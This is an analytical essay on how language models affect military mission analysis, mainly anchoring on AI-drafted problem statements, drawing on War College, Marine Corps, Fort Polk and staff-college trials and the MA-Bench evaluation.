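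The argument predates the exercise. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, held that war demands abduction, that machine learning offers only induction, and that more data or computing power can't close the gap. In May 2025, the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which Wilcox wrote with William Barry, cited them and made the same claim about generative AI, in almost the words that Wilcox and Metcalf later used. The July exercise therefore illustrates a view that Wilcox already held. Wilcox had been less doubtful in 2024, when he and Barry wrote in War Room, the college's online journal, that AI advisers could "augment the human imagination".

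The missed link to Taiwan is a poor example of failed abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf define abduction as inference about problems that have no precedent, but a link between Chinese aggression and Taiwan has many precedents, and GPT-4o's training data must have been full of them. More likely, the model kept to the scenario it was given. The students missed Taiwan too, and that does not show that Army strategists are incapable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf also do not report that anyone asked Donovan what else might explain the attack, which would have been an easy way to test their claim about prompting.

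Their claim is safest if limited to how one system behaved in 2025 when nobody asked it to look beyond the scenario. In 2026, AI produced counterexamples and proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, among other mathematical discoveries, which contradicts the general claim that such systems cannot produce anything new.

More recent tests of abduction itself have had mixed results. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. In one set, the four larger models chose the more plausible explanation connecting two observations between 88 and 94 percent of the time. The models did less well at revising their answers. In another task, they received evidence about a cyber-attack in four to six installments and named the likely attacker after each one, but they rarely changed their first answer.

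That result is relevant to a staff that asks a model whether its draft still holds after new reports come in, because the model may repeat the draft. The result needs some caution, however, because the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it where they could not switch it off, and because a model whose first answer is right has nothing to revise.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) would say that even the correct answers are not abduction. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they learned from people who wrote their reasoning down. They still think models can help people generate hypotheses, provided someone examines the results critically. Similarly, Pfaff considers AI particularly valuable for supporting abduction but describes the human ability as one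 it can "augment but not replicate".

This dispute matters less for anchoring than it seems to. A draft only has to be plausible to hold a staff's attention, whether or not it came from real abduction, and both sides agree that models are good at producing plausible drafts.

### Thinking before asking

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to spend time on a problem themselves before giving it to a model, to use the output to find their own blind spots, and to stop using the model whenever they no longer understand their plan. They also want officers to make models fail in training, so that officers have seen the models' limits before depending on one in an operation.

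The July 18 team had already followed part of this advice. It began the game without Donovan but, by Wilcox and Metcalf's account, still anchored once it was allowed to ask Donovan questions. A delay is evidently not enough if people can spend it waiting. They need to produce something in that time, as with Spurlin's silent writing. A half-page on the problem and the available resources would have given the players something to check Donovan's plan against.

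Busy staffs will be tempted to skip this. An operations officer at an Army division told Wilcox that staffs short of people or experience in a crisis often find it easier "to edit than create", according to the Modern War Institute article. Pfaff sees some sense in letting a model do the slow drafting and keeping people for the checking, since human staff estimates also contain mistakes and need checking. But Pfaff's condition is that the model must be able to do the calculations and terrain work that accurate planning requires, and Donovan did not meet it.

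Thinking first would probably not have helped the students on July 1, because they had left Taiwan out of their own thinking. Comparing their work with Donovan's answer would not have helped either, because it also left Taiwan out. A facilitator noticed the omission, having read other students' proposals and knowing what they tended to forget.

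## A Marine Corps college and an Army brigade using AI in mission analysis

Since the War College exercises of July 2025, language models have moved from trials into ordinary staff work. Two accounts by officers describe using the models in mission analysis, one from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College and the other from an Army brigade that planned a field exercise with AI tools. Neither account measured anchoring, but they show which officers use a model and how its drafts feed into a plan.

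### Models in staff work by late 2026

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to give headquarters AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for planning and wargaming. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, awarded Scale AI the contract in March 2025, and that the Indo-Pacific and European Commands would receive the system first. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in that year's Pacific Sentry exercise. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from an IEEE Spectrum report, describes agents that critique war plans and flag weaknesses the planners missed. In the extract, Goodman, the program's lead, conceded that a model can produce a plan that looks convincing but sends a warship through Australia.

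By October 2026 both commands were using the system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that draws on publicity for a Scale AI e-book. It reports that an unnamed research organization found planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with quality equal to or better than that of control groups. Without the organization's name or method, this remains a claim by the company that sells the system. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the same figure to planning as a whole. If mission analysis takes 30 percent of planning time, as FM 5-0 proposes, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten planning by only about 11 percent.

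NATO's operational command, Allied Command Operations, adopted Palantir's Maven Smart System for military planning in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Maven connects data from many command systems and lets users run AI models on that data. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that Maven reached full technical capability on June 22, 2026, and is cleared for NATO's classified network. Maven's director, Colonel Arnel David, later said it had more than 10,000 users, in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Everyone in Allied Command Operations had access by November 30, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, but David complained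 of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint.

By May 2026, 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, and more than 50,000 used Maven, according to the Pentagon AI chief's *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress (Stanley, 2026). These figures count users, so an officer who looks up a travel rule counts the same as one who has a model draft a problem statement. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on August 31, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) lists unclassified planning among ChatGPT's intended uses.

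*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who rejects any staff product that its author hasn't run through AI at least once. An officer can follow this rule by asking a model to criticize a finished draft, which keeps the officer's own framing of the problem, or by asking it to write the first draft, in which case the framing comes from the model. Another official warned against overselling the technology because government systems still lacked the agents that made that official far more productive at home.

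Testing has trouble keeping up with new models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A year-long study of how staffs respond to one model's drafts would probably come out after those staffs had switched to another.

### The 2023 trial at Marine Corps University

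The Marine Corps experimented early with using AI in planning. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, a model that volunteers from Scale AI built for an exercise at Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. The students had to plan how to deter an adversary short of war. The volunteers loaded Hermes with doctrine, open-source intelligence and research on deterrence, taught the students how to query it and recorded their questions.

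Students asked about trade, elections and Chinese infrastructure projects. They also asked about the adversary's doctrine, such as how it used diesel submarines, and used the answers to write enemy courses of action. They probably still framed the problem mostly themselves, because a student has to suspect that submarines matter before asking about them. But Jensen and Tadross warned that relying solely on a model's output risks confirmation bias. A student who asks only about a favored plan can get plenty of accurate information without learning anything that counts against the plan.

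Jensen taught at the university and Tadross worked for Scale AI, and they presented the trial as an illustration. Two years later, in the IEEE Spectrum extract, Tadross described a different role for officers using Thunderforge, in which they apply their judgment to options that agents have generated. Officers who start with those options can leave the initial thinking about the problem to the agents, which they couldn't do if they had to start by asking questions.

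### Who used the model at the Marine Corps college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports what the college learned from student surveys and the vendor's usage data. One author was on the faculty and the other had graduated from the course. The paper gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the differences it describes were.

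Students used the model most in the early steps of planning, especially mission analysis. Fewer used it later, though those who did reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu connect the early peak to divergent thinking, in which planners generate ideas before sorting them. Use may also have peaked early because mission analysis involves a lot of reading and because people are more inclined to try a tool while it is new. Chapa and Cantu themselves report that enthusiasm soon gave way to frustration, because most students struggled to get anything useful out of the model.

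Students were also more likely to use the model outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer was much keener on it when an exercise made him a sustainment planner, handling matters such as fuel and supplies. He expected it to know the basics of an unfamiliar field better than the finer points of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, saw little need for the model and often found its answers redundant. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because that exercise also came at the end of the year and had larger staffs, which gave students more people to ask. They often asked one another instead of the model.

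The artillery officer's choice was sensible, but it could put drafts in front of the people least able to challenge them. Suppose he fills the logistics post for the river crossing, and the model lists as a fact that the brigade has enough fuel to cross and attack the next day. A logistician would ask whether the estimate includes the fuel burned by hundreds of vehicles idling in a queue on the near bank. The artillery officer might not think of the queue and so accept the claim. He would spot a similar mistake about howitzers at once, but he has less reason to ask the model about them.

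The draft may still be better than anything he would have written alone. An officer who knows he lacks the expertise may be quicker to show the draft to a logistician. Chapa and Cantu did not measure any of this. An instructor could test it by putting one wrong fuel figure and one wrong artillery range into the same draft, then recording which officers catch which error.

Most officers in a fully staffed headquarters hold jobs they trained for, which limits the problem, but it could grow if headquarters shrink. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose using AI to reduce the part of a headquarters that produces information, including the work of synthesizing intelligence and keeping running estimates, each section's continuously updated assessment. They want each remaining officer to have more expertise and warn that cutting too many people would make a headquarters fragile.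 But a smaller staff has to cover the same subjects, so its officers would probably read more drafts outside their own fields.

Chapa and Cantu's remedy is to build the model further into planning. Teams would compare their own analysis with the model's at fixed checkpoints, including one in initial mission analysis, and could use prompts written in advance. Like Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think first, the comparison helps only if the team writes its own analysis before reading the model's.

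### The brigade at Fort Polk

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used an AI tool to produce the first version of its mission analysis during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the Army trains brigades in large field exercises. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, describe for the Modern War Institute how the staff divided the work between officers and machines.

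| Work | Who or what produced the first version | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, constraints, restraints and deadlines in the division's order | An AI tool | Interpreted and validated the list |
| Mission analysis | A second AI tool | Validated essential tasks; judged assumptions and risks |
| Courses of action | The plans officer, with the commander and operations officer, at a map | Did all of it by hand |
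| Brigade order | An AI tool, from a transcript of the plans officer explaining the plan aloud | Checked and corrected the draft |

The brigade sent its warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, within an hour of receiving the division's order. It then completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters leaves two-thirds of the planning time to its subordinates, so 23 hours suits an operation about three days away. The captains believe most brigades are slower but give no figures for them. Small Wars Journal (2026) does describe a direct comparison at the Army's staff college.

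The captains value the transcript method most. The plans officer talked through the operation for about twenty minutes, with intelligence and fire support officers adding detail, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The officers had framed the problem and settled the plan before the tool wrote anything, whereas in mission analysis the tool wrote first.

The tools gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map used to coordinate movement), invented plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order, and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains call the problem "hidden confidence" because the wrong passages read as smoothly as the right ones. Any of these errors could have led units to fire on their own side or miss a linkup. The section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat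 the output as validated.

This is good evidence that a disciplined staff can resist automation bias, at least in training. It is weaker evidence about anchoring, because officers can find every error on that list by checking the order or a map or redoing a calculation. Those checks would not reveal an omitted implied task or a problem statement that names only one crossing. The captains report no errors of that sort, perhaps because the tools made none or because nobody was looking for them.

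### Whether hand-built courses of action protect the plan

Lajeunesse and colleagues consider the limit on AI in course-of-action development their most important finding. They base this limit on doctrine, which has the commander frame the problem and make the decisions while the staff does the supporting work. They count the first draft of mission analysis as supporting work that involves much clerical labor and little conceptual judgment.

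Part of mission analysis fits that description. Copying specified tasks out of a long order is clerical, but working out the implied tasks and deciding what to treat as a fact take judgment. The captains allow for this by having officers validate the tasks and judge the assumptions, but those officers still start with a list that includes some items and leaves out others.

Suppose the division's order forbids crossing upstream of the highway bridge before midnight because its artillery will be firing there. An AI tool omits the time and lists the restraint as "no crossing upstream of the bridge". The planners draw up every course of action themselves, but they follow the listed restraint and so never consider the bend upstream, which is the best alternative to the bridge. This error is harder to notice than a bad suggestion because the planners never see the options it ruled out.

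M. L. R. Smith argues more broadly in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that AI can influence how people interpret their purposes, how they question their assumptions, and which options they generate. A rule about who writes the options covers only the last of these.

The rule gives some protection. At the map, the commander might point to the bend and ask why nobody is using it, and someone would then go back to the division's order to answer. Building a plan by hand also makes three officers explain their choices to one another, a step the War College team skipped when it asked Donovan for a solution. But planners are unlikely to revive an option they believe the division has forbidden. The best safeguard is for someone at the map to have read the division's order before seeing the tool's summary of it, but the captains do not say whether anyone had.

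### Time saved for understanding the problem

The captains would reply that AI drafting gives officers more time to understand the problem. They considered the main result of the rotation to be "cognitive time", meaning time for the commander and staff to work out what the problem is, picture the fight, accept risk and decide. Officers who don't have to copy tasks out of an order can spend that time asking what the order is meant to achieve.

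This is a serious reply, because without the tools the staff might well have been too busy assembling slides to discuss the problem at length. The Norwegian exercises also suggest that spending time on a problem can change how a staff frames it. If the brigade spent its extra hours this way, it may have questioned its frame more than a staff working by hand would have.

The captains don't show that the staff spent the saved time on the problem itself. Checking the output must have taken some of that time, and finishing orders early gave more of it to the battalions, as the Army intends. The captains don't estimate how long the staff spent on the problem, or give an example of something the staff came to see differently because it had more time. One such example would make the argument much stronger. A brigade could also record how many hours its commander and planners spend on the problem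 before they settle its wording, on one rotation with the tools and another without.

The captains also observe that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline "behaves fundamentally differently" from one with empty paragraphs. They count this in the draft's favor, but anchoring would also lead the two staffs to behave differently. Officers with a draft can start correcting it without first deciding what belongs in each paragraph. Any extra time helps against anchoring only if they spend some of it on possibilities the draft leaves out.

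### The model as questioner

The brigade's executive officer, who runs the staff, also had a model write pointed questions about the plan and took them to the meeting where the sections coordinate their work. One was about the brigade's biggest vulnerability during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions toward the enemy. Another was about what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack breached the enemy's obstacles thirty minutes early.

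If the model generates questions instead of draft answers, officers can't copy its output and have to work out the answers themselves. Its mistakes also do less harm, because a question based on a misreading wastes a minute of a meeting, while an invented control measure in an order could get soldiers killed. Questions might especially help officers working outside their specialties. For example, if the artillery officer in the logistics post gets a question about how much fuel vehicles burn while they wait to cross, he knows what to ask a logistician.

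A question can still anchor people, as one did in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. "What if the enemy destroys the bridge before dawn?" is worth asking, but it keeps everyone thinking about the bridge. Both of the captains' examples likewise take the plan for granted and ask how it might go wrong. The staff needs such questions at a coordination meeting, since by then it has a plan.

A staff could ask the model for questions earlier, when it has only the division's order. The questions might be which words in the order require the brigade to use the bridge, or which report in the packet is oldest. Officers would answer from the documents before reading any machine-written analysis. The captains do not report trying this, and it might not uncover everything. Donovan kept to a scenario that never mentioned Taiwan, and a model given only the division's order may also keep to the order's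 terms. The executive officer would have to ask specifically for questions about what the order leaves out.

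## AI-written problem statements at the Army's staff college

Thad Weist, who teaches tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there with a degree in data science, describe an experiment at the college in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis by standard methods, with minimal help from AI, while two others built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to produce a parallel brief. The agents passed their drafts to one another, whereas officers at Fort Polk checked each tool's draft themselves. The last agent wrote the brief without access to the order.

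Weist and Kepley wanted to know whether the agents could match the human staff's products and fill in for missing experts. They did not test anchoring, because no student had to plan from the AI brief. But they describe the agents' work in enough detail to show where a narrow problem statement could come from.

### Four agents and what each could read

| Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
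| Overall | All scenario documents, doctrine, the commander's guidance | Running estimates, constraints, facts and assumptions, tasks, shortfalls, risks |
| IPOE | The base order, its intelligence annex, doctrine | Terrain analysis, enemy situation, likely targets, intelligence gaps, collection plan |
| Combined | The output of the Overall and IPOE agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, criteria for judging courses of action |
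| Brief | The other agents' products | Slides |

Intelligence preparation of the operational environment (IPOE) produces the enemy estimate. Weist and Kepley liken the Combined agent to an executive officer or operations officer. They don't specify whether it could also open the order, but they state that the Brief agent could not.

The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1. To avoid bias, Weist and Kepley had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generate the agents' instructions. This may have kept the two students' preferences out of the analysis, but it also meant that one model's output strongly influenced what every agent would look for.

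The finished brief had no risk assessments, even though the Overall agent's duties included listing risks. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions but do not identify which agent's were at fault. If the Overall agent never produced a usable list, the Combined agent wrote its criteria without one. If the list was left out later, the criteria may reflect the risks, but a commander reading the slides could not see them. Barton would object in either case, since he regards the whole planning process as mainly a way to reduce risk.

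### How an omission reaches the criteria

A reader can notice missing risk assessments because a mission analysis brief normally contains them, but other omissions leave no visible sign. In the river-crossing example, suppose the engineer annex includes a survey showing that the bend upstream has firm banks and room for a floating bridge. The IPOE agent has no access to that annex, so its terrain analysis lists only the highway bridge. The Overall agent has the annex but reduces it to a line about the brigade's bridging equipment.

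The Combined agent then receives two reports that agree, and neither mentions the bend. It frames the problem as how the brigade can seize the highway bridge by dawn on day three. Its proposed criteria are the hours needed to secure the bridge and the losses in taking it.

Now suppose an officer thinks of the bend anyway and plans a crossing there. An attack down the highway would secure the bridge in 4 hours, and the crossing at the bend would reach it from behind in 12, so the highway attack is better on speed. But the bridge needs repairs before tanks can use it, so under the highway plan the division's last battalion would get across after 30 hours. With a floating bridge at the bend, it would get across after 20. The brigade's orders are to get the division across, and by that measure the crossing at the bend is better. The officers comparing the plans could apply the criteria correctly,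 with accurate figures, and still choose the worse plan.

One advantage of the chain is that the problem statement and the criteria have the same author, as Barton recommends, so they should fit together. In a hurried human staff, two officers might write them separately and produce criteria that have little to do with the problem. But a mismatch can also be a useful warning. If one officer had taken "hour at which the last battalion is over" from the division's order, it would have looked odd beside a problem statement about seizing a bridge, and someone might have asked why. A staff using agents could get the same warning by having an officer draft criteria from the order before reading the problem statement.

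Giving the later agents the order would also help. Weist and Kepley had already worked with Major Braxton Musgrove on a wargame at the college, which the three describe in *Accelerating Decision-Making* in Small Wars Journal. They chose a model for it that could process a million tokens at once, or well over a thousand pages. A Combined agent with similar capacity could probably have processed the full order and annexes, though it might have treated the survey as unimportant, as the Overall agent did in the example.

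Some chains will withhold the sources on purpose. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) proposes that NATO members keep sensitive data on their own systems and share only what agents derive from it, such as alerts, assessments and plans. This protects secrets, but if an ally's assessment leaves out the bend, the receiving staff, like the Brief agent, can't look it up.

Scale AI warns of a related danger it calls "wrong influence", in which a system's recommendations cut deliberation short or draw attention away from something important. It wants militaries to test agents across entire workflows. In a chain like the college's, a tester could plant one important item in an annex and see which agent leaves it out.

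### What the times and scores measure

Weist and Kepley report that the human staff took about five hours and the AI team took two, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The times listed for the human staff add up to 5.5 hours: 4.5 for analysis, half an hour for slides and half an hour for rehearsals. The five-hour figure may leave out the rehearsals, which would make the comparison fairer, since Weist and Kepley mention no rehearsal by the AI team.

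The difference is much larger in person-hours. Fourteen students working for five hours use 70 person-hours, while two working for two hours use 4. But the two hours do not appear to include time for a staff to check the brief, which Weist and Kepley consider essential. A staff that had not done the analysis would also need time to learn the situation from the slides. *Media Monitor* cites an unnamed source for a 36 percent saving, but that figure doesn't show how much time would still be saved after such checks.

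The scores measure how closely the AI brief resembled the human one, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The AI brief scored 60 percent overall and 90 percent without the graphics-heavy slides. The intelligence section scored 30 percent with its graphics counted, because the IPOE agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions but could not draw a map. Weist and Kepley do not explain who gave the scores or how.

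A high score shows only that the AI brief resembled the one the fourteen students wrote. If the students had asked how to seize the bridge, an AI brief would have earned full marks for asking the same question and lost some for asking how to get the division across. The scale can't reward an AI brief for improving on the students' brief, although Weist and Kepley believe the agents did improve on part of it. It also seems to penalize omissions lightly, since a brief with no risk assessments scored 90 percent.

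The two briefs could also resemble each other because both came from the same scenario, just as the War College students and Donovan both left out Taiwan.

### Clearer prose and the right problem

Weist and Kepley found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the students' "occasionally verbose drafts". An experienced tactics instructor's opinion on this is useful, and clarity matters because subordinates have to act on these statements. But the article prints neither team's statements, so readers can't tell whether the teams identified the same problem.

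Writers can also make a problem statement clearer by leaving out a doubt. "How does the brigade seize the highway bridge?" is clearer than "How does the brigade get the division across the river, given that the bridge may no longer carry tanks?" The second question is longer because its writer noticed that the engineer report on the bridge was old. Some of the students' extra words were probably padding, but some may have expressed doubts like this one.

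In an experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), teams of people and AI agents wrote ads, and independent raters judged their quality. Delegating work to the agents improved the text but was associated with more uniform ads. However, teams whose messages stuck to the task produced better ads without losing variety. Ads differ greatly from military plans, but a similar loss of variety would be hard to see in mission analysis, because a reader can judge the clarity of one problem statement without noticing that others are much the same.

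To judge which team had the better problem statement, the college would need a standard independent of both briefs. Before reading either statement, instructors who knew the scenario could list the obstacles and options that a good one should allow for. If the two briefs framed the problem differently, the college could also test anchoring by having two new groups of students plan from one brief each, then giving both groups the same contrary evidence.

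### The hidden assumptions

Weist and Kepley also claim that the AI's impartiality revealed hidden assumptions. They give no example from mission analysis, but there is one from the earlier wargame. A friendly battalion of three companies had to fix, or hold in place, an enemy force of more than five. The model, as adjudicator, left the battalion with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent. The staff thought this was far too optimistic.

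When the staff asked for the reasoning, the model's explanation cited the artillery, attack aviation and close air support, all fully available. The planners had apparently assumed, without noticing, that this support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with less effective support. The battalion's strength fell to 65 percent with marginal artillery, 70 percent with marginal air support and 55 percent with both.

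Weist, Kepley and Musgrove take these reruns as proof that the model's logic was sound. The reruns show that its results changed in a sensible direction when the inputs changed. But every figure came from the same model, so the reruns can't show that a real battalion would keep three-quarters of its strength. The planners may have discovered a mistaken assumption, or they may have given up a sound judgment because the model's explanation was fluent. Working through the doctrinal tables by hand, or asking an experienced officer who had not seen the model's result, would have been a better check.

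In either case, the planners questioned the result because they already had a rough idea of what should happen when three companies take on five. A reviewer who reads a finished problem statement before thinking about the problem has no such expectation, so a narrow statement is unlikely to surprise them.

The wargame also showed how much a staff's instructions can steer a model. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favored the friendly side. For the second course of action, the staff ran two agents in parallel and found the results far more realistic from the one that received only the main effort and key tasks. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove therefore recommended short prompts built around the commander's intent. Weist and Kepley, however, recommended detailed prompts after the mission analysis experiment, in which gaps in the instructions had left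 them without the risk assessments.

Both recommendations make sense for the task they came from, but a staff drafting a problem statement has reason to worry about both short and long prompts. A short prompt may leave out a product the commander needs, while a long one may include what the staff already believes. For example, an agent instructed to analyze the seizure of the bridge will probably return a problem statement about seizing it.

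### Whether review at the end would catch a narrow frame

Weist and Kepley accept their critics' points that staffs may trust polished output too much, that junior officers may lose skills, and that a well-organized draft can hide conflicts between priorities that officers would have exposed by arguing. They answer that human validation, training in how to task AI, and command oversight reduce these risks. They add that AI drafting frees officers for work such as creative problem framing.

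The captains at Fort Polk made a similar argument about saved time, but that argument fits poorly with an experiment in which the Combined agent wrote the problem statement. The experiment also provides little evidence about validation, because Weist and Kepley do not describe a staff reviewing the brief, what the staff found or how long the review took.

Review would catch some problems. Weist and Kepley noticed the missing maps and risk assessments, and the section chiefs at Fort Polk caught wrong times and units. Subtler errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct, as Breaking Defense (2025) notes about an Air Force test in which AI produced plans quickly but some were unworkable.

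Reviewers can also make a good plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people took part in planning everyday tasks with an AI agent. Their involvement lowered the quality of the plans overall, especially those that were perfect to begin with, but it improved one plan that contained a grammar error. Everyday tasks are much simpler to plan than a river crossing, but the result suggests that reviewers help most when a plan has a flaw they can see, and a narrow problem statement may have no obvious flaw.

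The end of mission analysis is also late to discover that the problem statement is wrong. According to the U.S. Army's article on planning failures, doctrine calls for commanders to refine their planning guidance at that point. A commander who bases that guidance on the agents' slides directs the whole staff to work from the agents' framing of the problem. AI does make a correction faster, since the college's agents needed only an hour to generate their products. If someone finds the survey of the bend, the staff can add it to the Overall agent's output and run the later agents again.

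Someone is more likely to find it if the staff reviews that output before the Combined agent runs. Officers could then compare the facts and tasks with the order before a problem statement can influence them. They could also ask for a list of the source passages that the agents had not used. The list would be long, because most of an order has little to do with how a staff frames the problem, but an engineer could check the passages from the engineer annex and would probably notice the survey.

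*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) describes a different kind of checkpoint, designed for software teams. The study compared teams that left planning entirely to AI with teams that planned without it, then used the results to design a mixed method. A Claude model drafts the list of work, a forecast and a risk log. The team reviews the drafts and must hold a structured session to identify risks and record assumptions. A session like that might have restored the college's missing risk assessments. But the team starts it after reading the model's risk log, so it is less suited to finding a different way to frame the problem.

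### Writing rival problem statements from the sources

A staff could instead have officers frame the problem while the agents are running. Two pairs of officers would each read the order and annexes and write a problem statement, without seeing the other pair's work or the agents'. An hour of this would take 4 person-hours, as much as the college's AI team used in total but a small part of the 70 that the full staff used.

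The staff would then compare which plans each of the three statements rules out. If the agents' statement rules out a floating bridge and one of the others allows it, the staff can ask the division whether it needs the existing bridge or only needs to be across the river.

The officers have to work from the original documents. If the staff asks the Combined agent for two more versions, it will write them from the same summaries, which don't mention the bend. A better use of AI would be to rerun the whole chain with another model and let its IPOE agent read every annex. That might produce a real alternative in about an hour, although the second model could overlook the same survey.

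Officers can overlook it too. All three statements may repeat a phrase from the order, so agreement among them would be only weak evidence that the phrase describes the real problem. A tired staff may also choose whichever statement reads best, and at the college that would probably have been the one the agents wrote. One officer could reduce that advantage by rewriting all three in the same plain format, without saying who or what wrote each, as long as the new versions kept the reservations in the originals.

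Weist and Kepley did not try rival problem statements, so the case for using them rests only on how the chain works. The college could test the idea with a new class by having half the pairs write a problem statement before reading the agents' version and half afterwards. Instructors would then count how many pairs in each group named an obstacle or option that the agents had left out.

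## Facts and assumptions in AI mission analysis: the MA-Bench results

The staff college scored its AI brief by how closely it resembled the students' brief, so it couldn't tell whether both had missed the same things. MA-Bench, a benchmark Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this problem. Planning experts listed what a sound mission analysis of each scenario should contain, and a language model checked briefs from twenty models against the lists. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Most of the failures were omissions, which an officer who corrects a draft line by line will have trouble finding because the missing items aren't in the text.

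### Ten invented crises

Each scenario is a packet of ten to twelve documents totaling about 36,000 to 243,000 characters. A packet might include the initiating order, an intelligence summary, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The places and governments are real, but the crises are invented. In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, and the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The packets deliberately include some unconfirmed reports and some figures that don't match between headquarters, and models earn credit for noticing these problems.

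The experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items. Of these, 1,100 are determinations, meaning facts or conclusions that a sound brief should state, and 157 are wrong moves that it should avoid. The experts also sorted the items into three levels:

- Stated items appear outright in one document, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone.
- Synthesized items require a model to combine several facts.
- Inferred items are planning judgments that no document spells out. One is that protecting Cuban civilians now conflicts with a separate instruction to prepare for regime change, because Havana could present the first as cover for the second.

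The levels are not always distinct. Gulf Guardian's strategic context says that the two efforts must stay apart "in fact and in perception", and the experts' condition for passing the inferred item on this point uses the same phrase, so a careful reader could pass it without inferring much.

Every model received the whole packet and a prompt listing twelve parts of the brief. None is a problem statement, and the closest is the restated mission, so MA-Bench provides much more evidence about facts and assumptions than about how models frame a problem.

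### How the scoring works

A determination earns 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and a wrong move costs 5 or 9. The score for a brief is:

score = (points for determinations made − points for wrong moves committed) ÷ (points for all determinations)

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example with three determinations worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one wrong move that loses 9. A brief with the first two determinations and no wrong move scores 14/16, or about 0.88. A brief with all three determinations and the wrong move scores 7/16, or about 0.44. A perfect brief scores 1, and a bad enough one scores below zero.

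Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest, at 0.574, followed by Grok 4.6 at 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.514. Gemma 4 31B came last at 0.302. With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order of neighboring models means little. Muse Spark made 59 percent of the determinations, and the headline 62 percent also counts the wrong moves it avoided.

Nobody knows whether 59 percent is bad, because no human staff wrote a brief for comparison. The experts who wrote the items had documents that the models were not given, including orders based on a finished mission analysis. Some items may therefore give credit for choices that look necessary only in hindsight.

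Studies of medical records suggest that people would miss a lot too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections most discrepancies were missing facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out fewer important details.

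AI has also done better with military examiners than on MA-Bench. In April 2026, faculty panels at the U.S. Army War College gave four commercial models the college's oral capstone examination, and no examiner failed any of them (U.S. Army War College, 2026). The two results are compatible because an oral examiner can ask about whatever an answer leaves out, whereas the MA-Bench judge marked it missing.

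### Stated, synthesized and inferred items

The detailed results pool sixteen of the twenty models. The other four are smaller or older models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran for comparisons within a model family. The sixteen made 58.1 percent of the stated determinations, 49.0 percent of the synthesized ones and 33.4 percent of the inferred ones, and the share fell in that order for every model.

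The inferred failures often look like near misses. One Claude Opus 5 brief on Gulf Guardian listed the Cuban regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence of the killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach.

More surprisingly, models missed four in ten facts that a document states outright. A 3,000-word limit explains part of this. The judge did not see text past the limit, and 255 of the 540 pooled briefs ran over it. Known facts, resources and criteria for judging courses of action came last on the prompt's list of parts, so they were the most likely to be cut off. Without the limit, scores rose by 0.098 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved into first place at 0.699.

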